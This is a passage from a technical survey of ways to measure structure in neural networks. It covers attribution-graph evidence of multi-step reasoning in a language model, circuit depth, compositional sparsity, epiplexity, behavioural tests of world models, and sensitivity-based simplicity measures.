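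In the graph for this prompt, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together these promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, so the two-step route and the shortcut operate in parallel.

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the original model's internal activity.

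| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| suppress the "capital" features | features for naming a capital weaken, while Texas features stay about the same |
| suppress the features for naming a capital | the model gives answers that aren't capitals |
| replace the Texas features with California features | the model answers "Sacramento" |

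The swap to Sacramento, which used California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, is the most convincing of these tests. The prompt still mentions Dallas, so the shortcut alone would not explain why the model named California's capital. The result also appears in the model's output, whereas some of the measured effects between features have to agree with the graph because of how the method works.

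The same approach gave evidence of steps that extend over several tokens. When the model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, and changing these features changed how the second line ended. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The published cases were selected from the successes, so they are good evidence that sequential steps happen but can't show how often. The one-quarter figure can't show this either, because it measures how often the method works.

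Most of this is compatible with the layer-skipping results, which came from different models. Two steps need only a few layers and could both fit in the first half of a network. Lindsey and colleagues also noticed that in many graphs the final token has important features at all layers, while earlier tokens have them only at early ones. Csordás and colleagues had found the same division in Llama, where late layers hardly affected later tokens.

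Csordás and colleagues make a stronger claim, that models don't break problems into subproblems and combine the solutions. The Dallas prompt is a counterexample, at least for Claude 3.5 Haiku and two steps. In an appendix, they accept that network circuits can combine simple operations over several layers. But they consider flexible composition unproven, in which a mechanism sometimes produces the answer itself and sometimes passes its result to another mechanism.

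In a summary of a later paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic describes a set of internal patterns in Claude called the J-space. For example, the model can use an active pattern for France to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. These patterns are smaller than other internal signals, but they causally affect the model's performance on multi-step tasks. Blocking them left the model fluent but removed its more complex abilities. A measure based on the size of each layer's contribution could easily overlook such signals.

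### Neither measurement gives a minimum depth

A function's circuit depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes it, but the experiments above examine only the implementation that training produced. That implementation can use many more layers than the function needs. Suppose each of a network's 80 residual layers rotates a two-dimensional vector by one degree. Removing the last 40 layers would leave the vector 40 degrees short of its final direction. Yet each layer changes the vector by only 1.7% of its length, and skipping one layer changes each later layer's contribution by only 1.7%, so by these measures the layers appear to do almost nothing and to be nearly independent. The function itself is shallow, because a single linear layer can rotate the vector by all 80 degrees.

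A later nonlinear step can also make a small contribution matter. If a layer raises a value from 1 to 1.01, and a later unit computes ReLU(100 · (x − 1)), the unit's output goes from 0 to 1. Skipping layers one at a time can also miss important layers when two of them hold copies of the same result and either copy is enough. Skipping either layer then has no effect, but skipping both would break the computation.

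The Dallas graph doesn't give a minimum depth either. It shows that the model takes two steps, but a table that lists the right capital beside each city would give the same answers without an intermediate state. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is in effect one entry in such a table. A single prompt can't establish the function's depth, because any function restricted to one input is a constant and needs no computation.

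We can learn more about the minimum number of layers a function needs by removing layers permanently. If the shortened model gives the same outputs on a set of inputs, the function needs no more layers than remain, on those inputs and at that level of accuracy. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, though its maths got worse. So half the layers were nearly enough for that test. A differently trained network might need only a quarter, even if this model did badly with more layers removed.

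## Structure as composition from small parts

Depth counts the steps in a computation but sets no limit on what one step can do. If a single step can depend on every input, it can be a lookup table for the whole problem. Tomaso Poggio of MIT and his collaborators define structure by limiting the number of inputs to each piece. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, call a function of n variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of small functions that meet two conditions. Each depends on at most k variables, where k stays the same as n grows, and their number grows no faster than a polynomial in n. For eight variables, one such function is

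f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)) )

It has seven pieces with two inputs each, and its graph is a binary tree. In other graphs, several pieces use the same intermediate result.

Furman reaches almost the same condition from the theory of computation. He proposes that a program is a composition of simple pieces that each interact with few inputs, because all the standard models of computation have this property. A Turing machine, the usual idealised computer, reads one cell of its tape at a time, and a Boolean gate reads two or three bits.

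### What small pieces save

Functions of few variables are cheap to approximate. Mhaskar and Poggio (2016), in *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*, compared a network with one hidden layer with a deep network whose connections follow the tree above. They assumed that the function, or each of its pieces, has m continuous derivatives of limited size, and asked how many units guarantee an error of at most ε at every input. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, give the answers as

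shallow: ε^(−n/m)

deep: (n − 1) · ε^(−2/m)

Both leave out constant factors. For m = 2 they give these numbers of units:

| Inputs | Error | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 700 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 100,000,000 | 150 |

The shallow network's exponent contains the total number of inputs, while the deep network's contains only the number of inputs to each piece, which is two. Going from 8 to 16 inputs therefore squares the shallow network's count. This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality.

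The proof handles each piece separately. A piece with two inputs takes about ε^(−2/m) units, which is 10 for an error of 0.1, and there are seven pieces. Errors add up from level to level, but the limit on the derivatives keeps each piece from magnifying the errors in its inputs, so the total over three levels is at most 3ε. To guarantee 0.1 overall, each piece needs a third of that error, which takes 30 units per piece and 210 in total. The constant in the formula includes this factor of three.

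The figure of 10,000 is for a guarantee that covers every smooth function of eight variables, including those with no tree structure. Some functions with the required tree are far easier, such as the average of eight numbers, which one hidden layer can compute with two ReLU units. Multiplication shows the advantage of depth better. Poggio and colleagues report that one hidden layer needs on the order of 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers, which is 256 for eight numbers and 4.3 billion for 32. By their count, a matching tree needs 42 units for eight numbers and 186 for 32.

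The theorem also assumes a smooth activation function that isn't a polynomial, which excludes the ReLU. This matters little, because Poggio and colleagues derive similar rates for ReLU networks when the steepness of the function being approximated is bounded.

A more important assumption is that the network's graph suits the function's. Take x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, and suppose that the network first combines x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, passing on one number from each pair. Any continuous function that maps x₁ and x₂ to one number gives some different pairs the same value, but x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ differs between those pairs for some values of x₃ and x₄. This network therefore fails however many units each piece has, while one that pairs x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ succeeds easily. The network's graph only needs to contain the function's. A densely connected network can contain many graphs, but training then has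 to find which connections to use.

### Anything a computer can run efficiently

Poggio and Fraser claim that every efficiently computable function, meaning one that can be computed in a number of steps polynomial in the size of its input, is compositionally sparse. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof, as does *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), a note that lists GPT-5 as an author.

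The proof represents a Turing machine's tape as a row of cells, with a new row for each step. The machine changes only the cell under its head and then moves the head by at most one place, so each cell depends on at most three neighbouring cells in the row before. A machine that stops after T steps can reach only about T cells, so about T² copies of one small rule describe the whole run. A few Boolean gates compute the rule, and a few ReLU units can replace each gate. For example, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND when x and y are 0 or 1.

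For functions of real numbers, the graph depends on a chosen precision, because the machine reads each input as a fixed number of bits. The function's slope must also be bounded, so that rounding the inputs changes the output only slightly. With 10 bits per input and a slope of at most 1, rounding changes the output by at most about 0.001.

Working with bits also keeps errors from building up, because Boolean gates are exact. In a chain of 100 real-valued pieces that can each double an error, a mistake in the first piece can grow by a factor of 2⁹⁹. The constants in the approximation rates above include such factors, so the rates don't apply to arbitrary long programs.

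The graph's depth has to grow with n, because a fixed number of levels can draw on only a fixed number of variables. *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) incorrectly defines the depth as fixed. Poggio and Fraser also state that compositional sparsity and efficient computability are equivalent, but this is true only if an efficient procedure produces the graph for each n. Otherwise, someone could choose each graph separately and build into it the answer to a problem that no efficient program solves.

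### Why the label says little about a trained network

Danhofer and colleagues call compositional sparsity "not very restrictive". This helps a theory of what networks can represent, but it is a serious weakness in a definition of structure. A computer can evaluate a trained network efficiently, so the function the network computes is compositionally sparse. The same is true if the network has random weights or has memorised its training data. Poggio accepts this in his 2026 essay, writing that any function an AI model computes must have a compositionally sparse representation, even if the trained network doesn't make it explicit. Both networks for addition modulo 5 in the background section therefore count as structured, including the one that only stores answers.

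The definition excludes most mathematical functions. Random tables on n bits need exponentially many gates in n, so a family of them doesn't qualify. But for a single n, a polynomial limit excludes nothing, as with circuit depth. Even a random table on ten bits qualifies, because it can be built as a tree of 1,023 selectors that each use one input bit to choose between two values.

Even among growing families, some functions qualify without having structure that a learner could use. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are functions with polynomial-size circuits that no efficient method can learn from examples. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently distinguish such a function from a random table.

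The same objection applies to Furman's account of programs. The limit on inputs can't distinguish the effective program from the whole forward pass, which also satisfies the limit once we split its sums into pairwise additions.

A function can also have many graphs. Parity of eight bits needs seven gates that each output 1 when their two inputs differ. These gates can combine the bits in any order, so there are 135,135 different binary trees, with depths from three to seven. Poggio and Fraser acknowledge that decompositions are usually not unique. For parity, even the smallest graph isn't unique, so the function has no single set of parts.

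### Grading the graph

One reply is to measure the size of a function's smallest graph instead of asking whether a graph exists. Parity of ten bits needs nine two-input gates, while a counting argument shows that nearly every random table on ten bits needs more than 60. Size therefore distinguishes parity from a typical random table, which the yes-or-no definition can't do. We have to specify how many inputs each gate may have when we report the size, because three five-input gates are enough to compute the same parity.

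We can also measure sharing, which is the reuse of intermediate results. Raising a number to the power 1,024 takes ten multiplications if each step squares the previous result, but 1,023 if the computation is written as a tree, where no result is used twice. Poggio and Fraser note that a tree whose pieces all take the same number of inputs has a number of pieces proportional to n, the function's number of inputs. So when a function needs many more pieces than that, its graph must reuse results or contain many pieces with fewer inputs.

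The pieces also differ in smoothness. In the general theorem of Poggio and colleagues, a piece with d inputs and smoothness m needs about ε^(−d/m) units to reach an error of ε, and the network's size is the sum over all pieces. Splitting can therefore help even when a function has only two inputs. The function |x² − y²| has a kink, so as a single piece with d = 2 and m = 1 it needs 10,000 units for an error of 0.01. Splitting it into the smooth function x² − y² and the absolute value of a single number reduces this to about 100.

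A disagreement about gravity shows why it matters how many constituent functions a definition allows. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) calls compositional sparsity intriguing but argues that a few functions of a few inputs don't determine the path of a mass under the pull of many others. Yet at each time step, an ordinary simulation calculates the pull between each pair of masses, adds the pulls and moves each mass a little. With ten masses and 1,000 time steps, that takes 45,000 pair calculations, each with few inputs. The example is a fair objection to Poggio and Fraser's informal summary, which mentions "few" constituent functions, but it doesn't refute the formal definition, which allows polynomially many.

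Mhaskar and Poggio give a reason to expect good grades in vision. They argue that a method for processing images should keep the same form when the image gets larger, so it should consist of small blocks that one can add or remove. The graph then grows in proportion to the image. Proportional growth is a much stronger claim than efficient computability, and it is more informative because it could be false of a particular task.

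As with circuit depth, the grade is a property of the function, and researchers can usually find only upper bounds for the best graph. Grading the parts that a particular network uses requires looking inside that network, as later sections do.

### Whether training finds the pieces

A small graph helps only if training can find it. Poggio argues in his 2026 essay that gradient descent avoids the curse of dimensionality because the number of parameters isn't exponential. Parity over a hidden subset of the bits is a counterexample, since it has a small graph and needs few parameters but is hard to learn.

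Danhofer and colleagues treat learning as a separate problem and describe cases in which the pieces do help. One is a staircase function, such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

with inputs of +1 and −1. Each term extends the previous one by a single variable. The term x₁ is correlated with the output by itself, so training can find it first and then build on it. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone is a parity, so it offers no such starting point. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Abbe and colleagues that SGD can learn staircase functions in polynomial time if it trains a specialised network layer by layer.

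Training data can also show the pieces directly. If the examples for a parity problem include the running parity after each relevant bit, every step is a function of two bits with only four cases to learn. Danhofer and colleagues generalise this to any efficiently computable function, provided there is training data for every piece of one decomposition of the function. They conjecture that chains of thought help language models for this reason. But the data supplies the decomposition here, so learning the function this way wouldn't show that training can find a decomposition without that help.

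Poggio and Fraser conjecture that transformers find sparse graphs through attention. To complete "The red apple fell from the", for example, a trained model would rely mainly on "apple", "fell" and "from". However, an attention layer has to compare all the words to select the few that matter, so its output also depends on the others.

In 2016, Poggio and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment on networks with a suitable graph already built in. In one, they trained a shallow network and a tree-shaped one with the same number of parameters on 60,000 examples of a four-input function, and kept the best of 200 training settings for each. In the other, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two had four layers in which each unit took input only from a 3 × 3 patch of the layer below. One of these used the same weights at every position, as convolutional networks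 normally do, and the other didn't. Both clearly beat fully connected networks with two and five layers. Local connections therefore helped even without shared weights, which supports the claim that a suitable graph matters. The experiment can't show whether a fully connected network would learn that graph.

Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2024 result that SGD can identify, in the first layer, which inputs a function depends on. They list as open questions whether SGD also recovers the function's intermediate pieces, and which decomposition a network would learn when there are several.

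*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) covers the related question of how much data a network needs. Earlier guarantees required fewer parameters than training examples, which is rarely true of large networks. Huang and colleagues instead limit the product of the layers' weight sizes and allow any number of units above a minimum. Their error bound falls faster with more data when each piece has fewer inputs and is smoother, and more slowly when the graph has more levels.

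However, the bound is weak for small problems. For a binary tree on eight inputs with pieces of smoothness 2, it falls as N^(−1/14), where N is the number of training examples, so halving it takes about 16,000 times as much data. The classical rate for arbitrary functions of eight inputs with the same smoothness is N^(−1/3), so halving that bound takes only eight times as much. For such binary trees, the new bound improves faster than the classical one only when there are at least 128 inputs. Huang and colleagues note that nobody knows whether their bounds are the best possible. The guarantee applies to the network with the lowest training error within the weight limit, and gradient descent may not find that network.

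In a 2026 essay, Poggio predicts that researchers should be able to remove most of the weights in a trained transformer's feed-forward layers with little loss of accuracy. He argues that these layers must consist of pieces with few inputs if efficient computability implies compositional sparsity. He mentions evidence that language models can lose up to 99% of their weights in some cases, but gives no source for the figure. Removing 99% of the weights in a layer with 4,096 inputs would leave each unit with about 41 inputs.

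The theorem guarantees that some sparse graph computes the function, but not that the trained weights resemble it, so the prediction doesn't follow. We can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the model's outputs by adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it, with a small correction for normalisation, but this generally makes sparse weight matrices dense. Pruning experiments can therefore test whether training arranges the weights sparsely, but a failure to prune wouldn't be evidence that the function lacks a sparse graph.

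## Structure as the regularity a model captures

Compositional sparsity describes how a function is put together from parts. "Structure" can also mean the amount of regularity in something, such as a set of training data. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure this, because random strings score highest. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity close to 1,000,000 bits, although they contain nothing that helps predict the next toss. A million zeros have a complexity close to zero, and a novel falls in between.

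A two-part description separates regularity from noise. The first part states the regularities, and the second picks out one string among all those that share them. Suppose a million-bit string contains 100,000 ones in no particular order. The first part is the short statement "a million bits, 100,000 of them ones". About 2⁴⁶⁹⁰⁰⁰ strings fit that statement, so the second part takes about 469,000 bits, and nearly all of the string's complexity is noise.

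### Sophistication, effective complexity and logical depth

Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, is the length of the first part. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a simple version:

sophistication of x = min K(S) over sets S for which K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c

K(S) is the length of the shortest program that describes the set S, and K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given S. The condition requires x to be a typical member of S. If picking x out of S takes nearly log₂|S| bits, the set has captured all the regularity in x. The constant c is the amount of slack allowed.

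Effective complexity, from Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd (1996), makes a similar split with a probability distribution in place of the set. It is the length of a short description of a distribution for which the string is typical. Bennett's logical depth measures time instead of length:

logical depth of x = the shortest running time of any program that outputs x and has length at most K(x) + c

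The table compares three strings of a million bits each. The last is the output of a short program that runs for a very long time, and we assume that no program of nearly the same length produces it faster.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Sophistication | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| all zeros | very low | very low | low |
| coin tosses | about 1,000,000 | very low | low |
| output of the slow program | very low | very low | high |

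The coin tosses have low sophistication because they are typical of the set of all million-bit strings, which takes one line to describe. Their depth is also low because a program can print them directly. The slow program's output has low sophistication too, because the set containing only that string has a description about as short as the program. The output differs from the string of zeros in having greater logical depth, but depth is a running time and doesn't measure how much there is to learn from a string.

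Finzi and colleagues have two objections to sophistication as a measure for machine learning. The first is that nobody can identify a highly sophisticated string. Such strings exist, but a theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that no formal system can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits. The second is that sophistication allows unlimited computing time, so an encrypted message counts as having a short description even if no real observer could find that description.

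Simply adding a time limit to Koppel's original definition of sophistication gives every string the same tiny sophistication. In that definition, the first part is a program and the second is the data it runs on. An interpreter for a universal language could serve as the first part for every string, with all the regularities moved into the data. Koppel ruled this out by requiring the program to halt on any data, which such an interpreter doesn't do. With a time limit, however, a clock can stop the interpreter when the time is up, so it always halts and meets Koppel's requirement.

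### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem by describing a source of data instead of a single string. Let X be a random dataset, and consider only programs P that can sample datasets and calculate the probability of any given one within T steps. P* is the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over datasets. The second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data using the program's probabilities. The two parts of the minimum are

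epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the structural information and time-bounded entropy the random information, for an observer with T steps to spend.

Suppose an observer has to predict the final states of many runs of a simulation from their starting states. The final states total 10,000 bits, and only three programs help predict them.

| Program | Running time | Length | Bits to specify the data | Total |
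|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses simple frequencies | short | 100 | 9,000 | 9,100 |
| tracks recurring patterns | medium | 2,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| simulates every step | long | 300 | 0 | 300 |

With a small budget, only the first program is fast enough, so epiplexity is 100 bits. It rises to 2,000 bits with a medium budget and falls to 300 with a large one. Epiplexity also depends on the amount of data. With only 1,000 bits to predict, the pattern tracker would need 2,600 bits in total and the frequencies would need only 1,000, so epiplexity would be 100 bits even with the medium budget.

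Pseudorandom generators show how much the time limit matters. A generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. If it stretches 256 bits to a million, the output has at most 256 bits of ordinary entropy, and an observer with unlimited time could find the seed by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an efficient observer, the output has close to the maximum time-bounded entropy of a million bits and almost no epiplexity. A long pseudorandom string therefore counts as noise, even though a short, fast program produced it.

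### Measuring epiplexity from training runs

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. They measure how many bits it takes to describe the training process that produced a network's weights. Counting the bits in the weights themselves would overstate what the network has learned, especially if a large model was trained on little data.

The simpler of their two methods, prequential coding, uses the loss curve. Before each training example Zᵢ, the current model Pᵢ assigns it a probability, which gives its cost in bits. The model then trains on the example. Someone with the same starting network could decode the examples one by one and reproduce the final model P_M. Subtracting the cost of the same examples under the final model leaves an estimate for the model alone:

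|P| ≈ Σ ( log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ) )

The estimated structure is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the losses on five successive examples are 10, 7, 5, 4 and 4 bits and the final loss is 4, the estimate is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. The estimate is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for very simple data, where it falls almost at once.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result may not be an upper bound. It also doesn't guarantee that a program of that length would run within the time limit. Their stricter method, requential coding, trains a student model on text that a teacher model generates. The code only has to encode how the teacher's predictions differ from the student's, so its length is roughly the sum of the KL divergences between the two over all training steps.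 The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods often rank datasets similarly.

Finzi and colleagues put the running time of requential coding at two to ten times that of the simpler method. *Requential Coding* (2026) gives figures of about 2.33 times the arithmetic and twice the memory of ordinary training when teacher and student have the same architecture and batch size. Neither method provides a signal for each batch that takes little compute and that gradient descent could follow, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out, so developers can't easily train a model to increase epiplexity directly.

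The time limit covers both training and use. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens and then running it on M tokens takes about 6ND + 2NM operations. If N is 160 million and D and M are both 5 billion, the total is 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The researchers vary the model size and the amount of training, then keep the combination with the shortest total description at each budget. They search only transformers trained with one method, so a different kind of model could give a different value for the same data.

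### New structure from a fixed rule

A deterministic process f can't add much Kolmogorov complexity, because K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with rules that fit into a few hundred bytes and ended with a network of tens of millions of parameters. Epiplexity can account for such cases because an observer with limited time can't rerun the process.

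Finzi and colleagues tested this with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule. The researchers trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, and measured the information in 100 million tokens of final rows.

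| Rule | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low |
| 30 | low | high |
| 54 | high | medium |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row has simply moved 48 places to the right. Models learned this quickly but made no progress on rule 30. Rule 54 produces moving patterns called gliders, which collide in regular ways, and the loss on it kept falling as training continued. All three rules have eight-bit descriptions and ran for the same number of steps, so neither the length of the rule nor the work of running it explains the difference.

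A second experiment used 64 steps of rule 54 and varied the compute budget. Some models predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out a row every four steps. With little compute, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly gave the shorter description, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had probably learned the rule. They expect such drops to be rare with natural data, because simulating it exactly would take far too much compute.

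*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to simulated markets, argues that epiplexity can collapse if the observer also receives the simulator's code. For this to happen, the observer needs enough compute to run the code. Rule 54 takes only eight bits to state, so giving it to an observer who can't run all 64 steps barely reduces epiplexity.

The proven results are weaker than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, that there are data sources whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the size of the data in bits. For a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20. They conjecture that a short generating program can produce data with far more structure than the program contains.

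### Hidden information and the order of the data

Predicting data can require a method that its source never used. In another experiment, a program drew up a random table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols follows another, then generated a 512-symbol sequence from it. The models saw the table with the entries for none, some or all of the symbols missing, followed by the sequence. With no entries missing, a model only has to look up the probabilities. With all of them missing, it has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence, which the program that generated the data never did. With some missing, it needs both methods, and measured epiplexity was higher than in either extreme case.

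The order of the data also affects how much structure a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the board followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the final board is much harder than working out the board from the moves. At larger budgets, putting the board first gave higher epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. After further training on 50,000 examples, the board-first model did about as well as the other on chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues stress that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

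With 5 billion tokens of each kind of natural data and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, web text had the most epiplexity, chess came next and small greyscale images had the least. The images contained the most information overall, but over 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels.

For larger datasets they used published fits of how loss falls with more data. If the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D is (D₀/D)^β, the estimated epiplexity of M tokens approaches

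β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · M^(1−β)

as compute grows. For a trillion tokens of text, the fitted values β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 × 10⁹ give about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. For images of 32 × 32 pixels the result is about 5 billion bits. These figures use the loss-curve method, which tends to overestimate, and they depend on the encoding. Converting the images into learned codes before training raises the figure to about 14 billion bits for the same number of tokens.

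Finzi and colleagues suggest that epiplexity could help developers choose training data. Selecting data whose loss was falling fast improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model on other tasks and also raised its estimated epiplexity. But the loss-curve estimate increases when the loss falls a long way during training, so this method comes close to selecting data for a high estimate. The rise is therefore weak evidence that higher epiplexity caused the improvement.

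### Whether a model has captured a given domain

Epiplexity counts bits of structure regardless of what they are about. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a behavioural definition for a specified domain, such as a game or a street map. The domain has finitely many states, and its current state determines which continuations are possible. A sequence model has recovered the domain if, after any valid history, it can generate exactly the continuations that the domain allows. It must therefore treat histories that lead to the same state alike, and distinguish histories that lead to different states.

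Checking only whether a model's next step is legal can miss a complete failure. Vafa and colleagues describe a simplified Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that chooses each column with probability 1/7 has no information about the board. But if each column holds 1,000 disks, 99.3% of possible positions have no full column ((1000/1001)⁷), so the model's moves are nearly always legal.

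Telling two positions apart can take several moves. Suppose that each column holds three disks. One game opens with two disks in column 1, and another with one disk in column 1 and one in column 2. Any column is a legal next move in both games. However, playing column 1 twice more is legal only in the second game. Vafa and colleagues use the shortest continuations that separate two states in this way to build two tests:

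- The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model wrongly allows a continuation after only one of them.
- The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model finds, and precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that are correct.

The model that picks columns at random has a recall of zero, because it allows every continuation after every history.

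The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in their data. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route, but the tests showed that they were far from recovering the street map. Maps reconstructed from their directions had flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. The test results depend on how likely a continuation must be to count as one the model allows, but that choice doesn't fully explain the failure, because the models' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

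### Testing how a model learns something new

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a trained model generalises from a little new data. In the simplest case, they label each state of a domain 0 or 1 at random, train the model on a few labelled histories, and record its predictions for others. After repeating this with many random labellings, they calculate

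respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A model that always predicts 0 scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. A model that learned every state's label would score 1 on the first and about ½ on the second, because two random labels agree half the time. For continuous states, the model is compared with an idealised learner that receives the true state.

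Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted planets' positions accurately even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If it had captured Newtonian mechanics, it should have generalised easily from these, but it predicted forces poorly. The formulas they fitted to its predictions bore no resemblance to Newton's law and changed with the sample of data.

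The choice of task may explain part of this failure. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a model can predict orbits well without representing that mass, even though the force on the planet is proportional to it. This wouldn't explain why the model got the effect of distance wrong. The extra training might also have failed to use information that the network did contain. In that case, the failure would be weaker evidence about what the network had learned, though just as bad for someone who wants to adapt the model to a new task.

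In the board game Othello, the models tended to group positions by their legal next moves, even when the boards differed. This grouping is enough to predict a legal next move but not to track the game. Across domains, models that scored better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the true state.

A model can learn a lot of structure and still fail these tests. Listing where each of Manhattan's 9,846 streets leads would take about 120,000 bits. A network could learn more than 120,000 bits about common routes and the frequency of turns without having a usable map. In the experiment with rule 54, measured epiplexity was highest for models that had probably learned many patterns and their collisions, and it fell once a model seemed to have found the rule. A behavioural test for the rule would probably rank these models in the opposite order.

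Researchers must also specify the domain's states before they can run the behavioural tests. The tests can show that a model hasn't captured Newtonian mechanics, but they reveal what it learned instead only if researchers guess an alternative and test that too, as they did with legal moves in Othello. Nobody has a complete list of states for ordinary text, but a language model's loss curve gives a rough estimate of epiplexity.

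## Simplicity of the input-output function

Epiplexity measures how much a model can learn from data. The simplicity of the function that a trained model computes is a separate property, which researchers can measure from inputs and outputs alone. Some measures track how much the output varies as the input changes, and others track how short a description of the outputs can be. Parity varies more than a random table but has a shorter description, so a bias towards functions that vary little and a bias towards functions with short descriptions need separate evidence.

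### Sensitivity, degree and frequency

For a function f of n bits, write x⁽ⁱ⁾ for the input x with bit i flipped. Then

average sensitivity = average over all x of the number of i with f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ≠ f(x)

The same number comes from writing f as a polynomial. If the bits and the output take the values +1 and −1, every function is a unique sum of products of its inputs. The majority of three bits, for example, is

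½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The squared coefficients always add up to 1. The average sensitivity is the sum of each squared coefficient times the number of bits in its product, here ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¾ = 1.5. Counting flips directly gives the same value. When all three bits agree, no single flip changes the majority. At each of the other six inputs, two of the three possible flips change it, which makes 12 changes over eight inputs.

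The degree is the number of bits in the largest product with a nonzero coefficient. It is 3 for both the majority and the parity of three bits, although parity has twice the average sensitivity. Degree does not depend on the size of the nonzero coefficients, so a ten-bit function that outputs 1 on exactly one input has degree 10, the same as ten-bit parity, even though its average sensitivity is only 0.02.

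For functions of a real number, waves take the place of products. If f is a sum of waves aₖ sin(2πkx), then

mean frequency = Σ k · aₖ² / Σ aₖ²

Derivatives give more weight to fast waves, because differentiating a wave of frequency k multiplies its height by 2πk. For example, 3 sin(2πx) + 0.1 sin(60πx) is a large slow wave with a small fast ripple. The ripple raises the mean frequency only from 1 to 1.03 but doubles the steepest slope, so two measures of variation can lead to different conclusions about the same curve.

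### Derivatives and frequency in image classifiers

A common way to measure variation in a large image model is to blend one photograph gradually into another and add up the changes in the model's output along the way. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, object that this confuses complicated functions with steep ones. Outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 along the path change by 3 in total, and so do outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 1, although the first sequence is a straight line and the second a zigzag. For functions of one number they propose

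complexity = d · M_d / (M₀ + M₁ + … + M_d)

where M_k is the size of the k-th derivative and d is the order of the highest one. Multiplying the function by a constant leaves the value unchanged.

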